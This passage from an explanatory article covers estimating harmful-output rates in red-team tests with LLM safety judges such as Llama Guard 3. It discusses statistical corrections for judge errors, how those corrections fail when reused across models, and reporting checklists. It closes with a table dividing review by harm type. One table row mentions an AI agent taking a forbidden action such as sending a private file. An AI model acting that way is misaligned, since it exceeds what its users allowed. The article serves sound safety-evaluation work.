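Suppose a team used Llama Guard 3 on a very large batch and had labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs. The corrected rate of 4.6% would have a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points either way. Almost all of that margin comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most outputs are harmless and a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, the team would label eight or nine harmless outputs for every harmful one, which would reduce the margin to about 2.2 points. A random sample of 200 does about as well. A team that also wants to know what its judge misses needs more harmful examples than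 either method provides.

A judge is worth using only if it is accurate enough to make the estimate more precise than human labels alone. If the team had ignored Llama Guard 3 and counted the harmful outputs in a random sample of 200, the margin would have been about 2.9 points, so the judge helps only a little. The judges in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark make far more mistakes. With their error rates and a true harmful rate of 10%, a team using them would need about 12 times as many labels to match the precision of counting. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human votes alone.

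The simpler correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision. For Llama Guard 3, this gives 6.25% × 45/65, or 4.3%, which is slightly low because the correction ignores the three harmful outputs the judge missed. For the HarmBench classifier, which missed 21, it gives only 2.6%.

Precision also depends on how common harm is. If a new attack raised the true rate of harmful outputs to 20% and Llama Guard 3 made errors at the same rates as before, it would flag 20.4% of outputs. Multiplying by the old precision would give 14.1%, while the formula with sensitivity and specificity would give the correct 20%. Lee and colleagues show more generally that corrections become biased if they assume a flag is as likely to be right in the new batch as in the labelled sample. Scaling by precision is reasonable when the labels come from the same batch and the judge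 misses few harmful outputs.

### Reusing a correction on another model

Sensitivity and specificity can change too. Suppose a new model has the same true rate of 4.6%, but writes refusals in a style that Llama Guard 3 often misreads, so its specificity falls to 95%. The judge will now flag about 9.1% of outputs. If the team doesn't notice the change and uses the old specificity, its corrected rate will be:

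(0.091 + 0.9798 − 1) / 0.9173 ≈ 7.7%

The new model will look about two-thirds more likely to give harmful replies than the old one, even though the two are equally safe. The correction widens this false gap from 2.8 percentage points to 3.1.

Something similar would happen with real data from the eight-judge study, where the HarmBench classifier caught most of Llama-2's harmful outputs but missed most of Llama-3's. A team that used the classifier's error rates on Llama-2 to correct the classifier's 1.9% rate for Llama-3 would lower it to 0.9%, moving it further from the 5.0% rate based on human labels.

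In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that correcting for an LLM judge's errors can make its results less accurate. He used LLM judges to compare how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from a standard test. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, so the wrong result also looked statistically significant.

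The cause was the correction's divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For this judge, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the other figures. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but it widened the interval to a useless range, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

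Among the methods he tested, Fiedler found that one called PPI++ generally worked best. It starts from the rate people find in a labelled sample of the model's own outputs, then adjusts it if the judge flags a different share of the whole batch than of the sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate in the whole batch − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight w gets smaller as the judge gets worse, so with a very poor judge the estimate is close to the rate from human labels. Suppose people label 5% of a sample harmful, and Llama Guard 3 flags 7% of the sample but only 6.25% of the batch. The higher flag rate suggests that the sample probably contains slightly more harm than the batch. With a weight of about 0.7, which suits a judge this accurate, the estimate falls to about 4.5%.

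Even PPI++ exaggerated Gemma's lead in biology, putting it at about 15 points. The two models were almost level on mathematics questions, but the shared correction wrongly put Gemma clearly behind, although the judge's error rates on the two models had looked similar enough to justify sharing a correction.

Lee and colleagues are more favourable to reusing error rates. They show that the correction still works when the true rate changes, provided that the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs stay the same. Fiedler shows that the correction can fail when those error rates change. His questions had right and wrong answers and were not about harm, but the HarmBench classifier's record on Llama-3 shows that red teams have the same problem. A team comparing two models should label outputs from both. It should also label new outputs after a safety fix, because the fix may change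 how the model words its refusals.

### Report the criterion, judge, cutoff and label counts

Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their harm criterion and report the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff. They also suggest checking the judge against a small labelled sample, noting the annotators' relevant expertise, and considering whether conclusions hold under more than one judge. The version matters because a company can change a model it hosts. Wan and colleagues, for example, give May 2026 as the date they used OpenAI Moderation.

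Fiedler's checklist covers the statistics. A report should state:

- whether the rate is raw or corrected, and by which method
- whether it describes one model or compares two
- how many labels the team used to measure the judge's errors, and whether they came from each model under test
- a confidence interval, and which sources of uncertainty it includes
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals
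- for a comparison, how much the judge's accuracy differs between the models

Finally, he recommends making a weaker claim when these figures look bad, instead of trying other corrections until one gives a better result.

This doesn't have to take much space. A report on the Llama Guard 3 example could state that the judge ran without its official list of hazards and gave only safe or unsafe verdicts, so there was no cutoff to choose. The judge flagged 65 of 1,040 outputs from two models under one attack. One annotator labelled every output by a written criterion that varied with severity, and by those labels it missed 3 of 48 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 20 of 992 harmless ones. Readers could then work out the precision, the corrected rate and a rough margin of error, which they couldn't do from the 6.25% flag rate alone.

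### Tests that leave out the hard cases

Another way to get more reliable scores is to test only the harms that automated judges assess well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 of the study's 100 harmful requests on which the judges most often matched the human labels. The judges' average accuracy was 70% on this subset, up from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a caption.

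Scores on such a test should be steadier, which helps when comparing attack methods. But part of the improvement is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and measure the accuracy. The judges were also only 70% accurate, so the test still needs human checks.

The bigger problem for a company is that ReliableBench leaves out the requests that are hard to judge. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of the 41 requests that are easy to judge and to 20% of the other 59. Its rate on the shorter test will be 2%, compared with about 12.6% on all 100. Human judgement is most valuable for the requests that software judges unreliably, so a team that uses a test like this should give those requests to reviewers and report the two results separately. Otherwise, its results may become more consistent because it no longer tests for the harms it was worried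 about.

### Dividing the work by type of harm

The table below gives a starting point for each type of harm, based on measured error rates where they exist and on practitioners' experience otherwise. "Sampled review" means that people read the disputed outputs and a random sample of those that the judges passed. "Every case" means that people read every output in the part of the test that covers that harm, which may be a few hundred conversations.

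| Type of harm | Who judges it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A banned term or an exact password in the output | Tool alone | A program can check for the exact text, as long as the team wants to know only whether it appears |
| An AI agent taking a forbidden action, such as sending a private file | Tool with sampled review | Software can record the action, but automatic scoring sometimes fails |
| Explicit hate speech or sexual content in a widely used language | Tool with sampled review | Microsoft's red team found that LLM judges handle these well, but quotations and refusals can still cause false alarms |
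| Fake news and fake reviews | Tool with sampled review | Some judges have no category for misinformation, and others miss much of it |
| Song lyrics, or advice about drugs | Tool with sampled review by a lawyer | A lawyer can write the rule for each country, but has to check that the judge follows it |
| Any harm in a language in which nobody has checked the judge | A native speaker reads every case, then sampled review if the judge proves accurate | Accuracy in English doesn't show that a judge will recognise an insult or bad advice in another language |
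| Replies to people who may be suicidal | A clinician reads every case | In the most detailed comparison with clinicians, even the best judge missed about one in seven of the most dangerous replies |
| Instructions for chemical or biological weapons | A scientist reads every case except plain refusals | Useless and useful instructions look alike, and one miss could be very serious |
| Manipulation that builds up over a conversation | A person reads every whole conversation | Each message may look harmless, and few practitioners have tested judges on long exchanges |
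| A harm that no existing list covers | A person reads every case | Nobody has yet written a criterion for a judge to apply |
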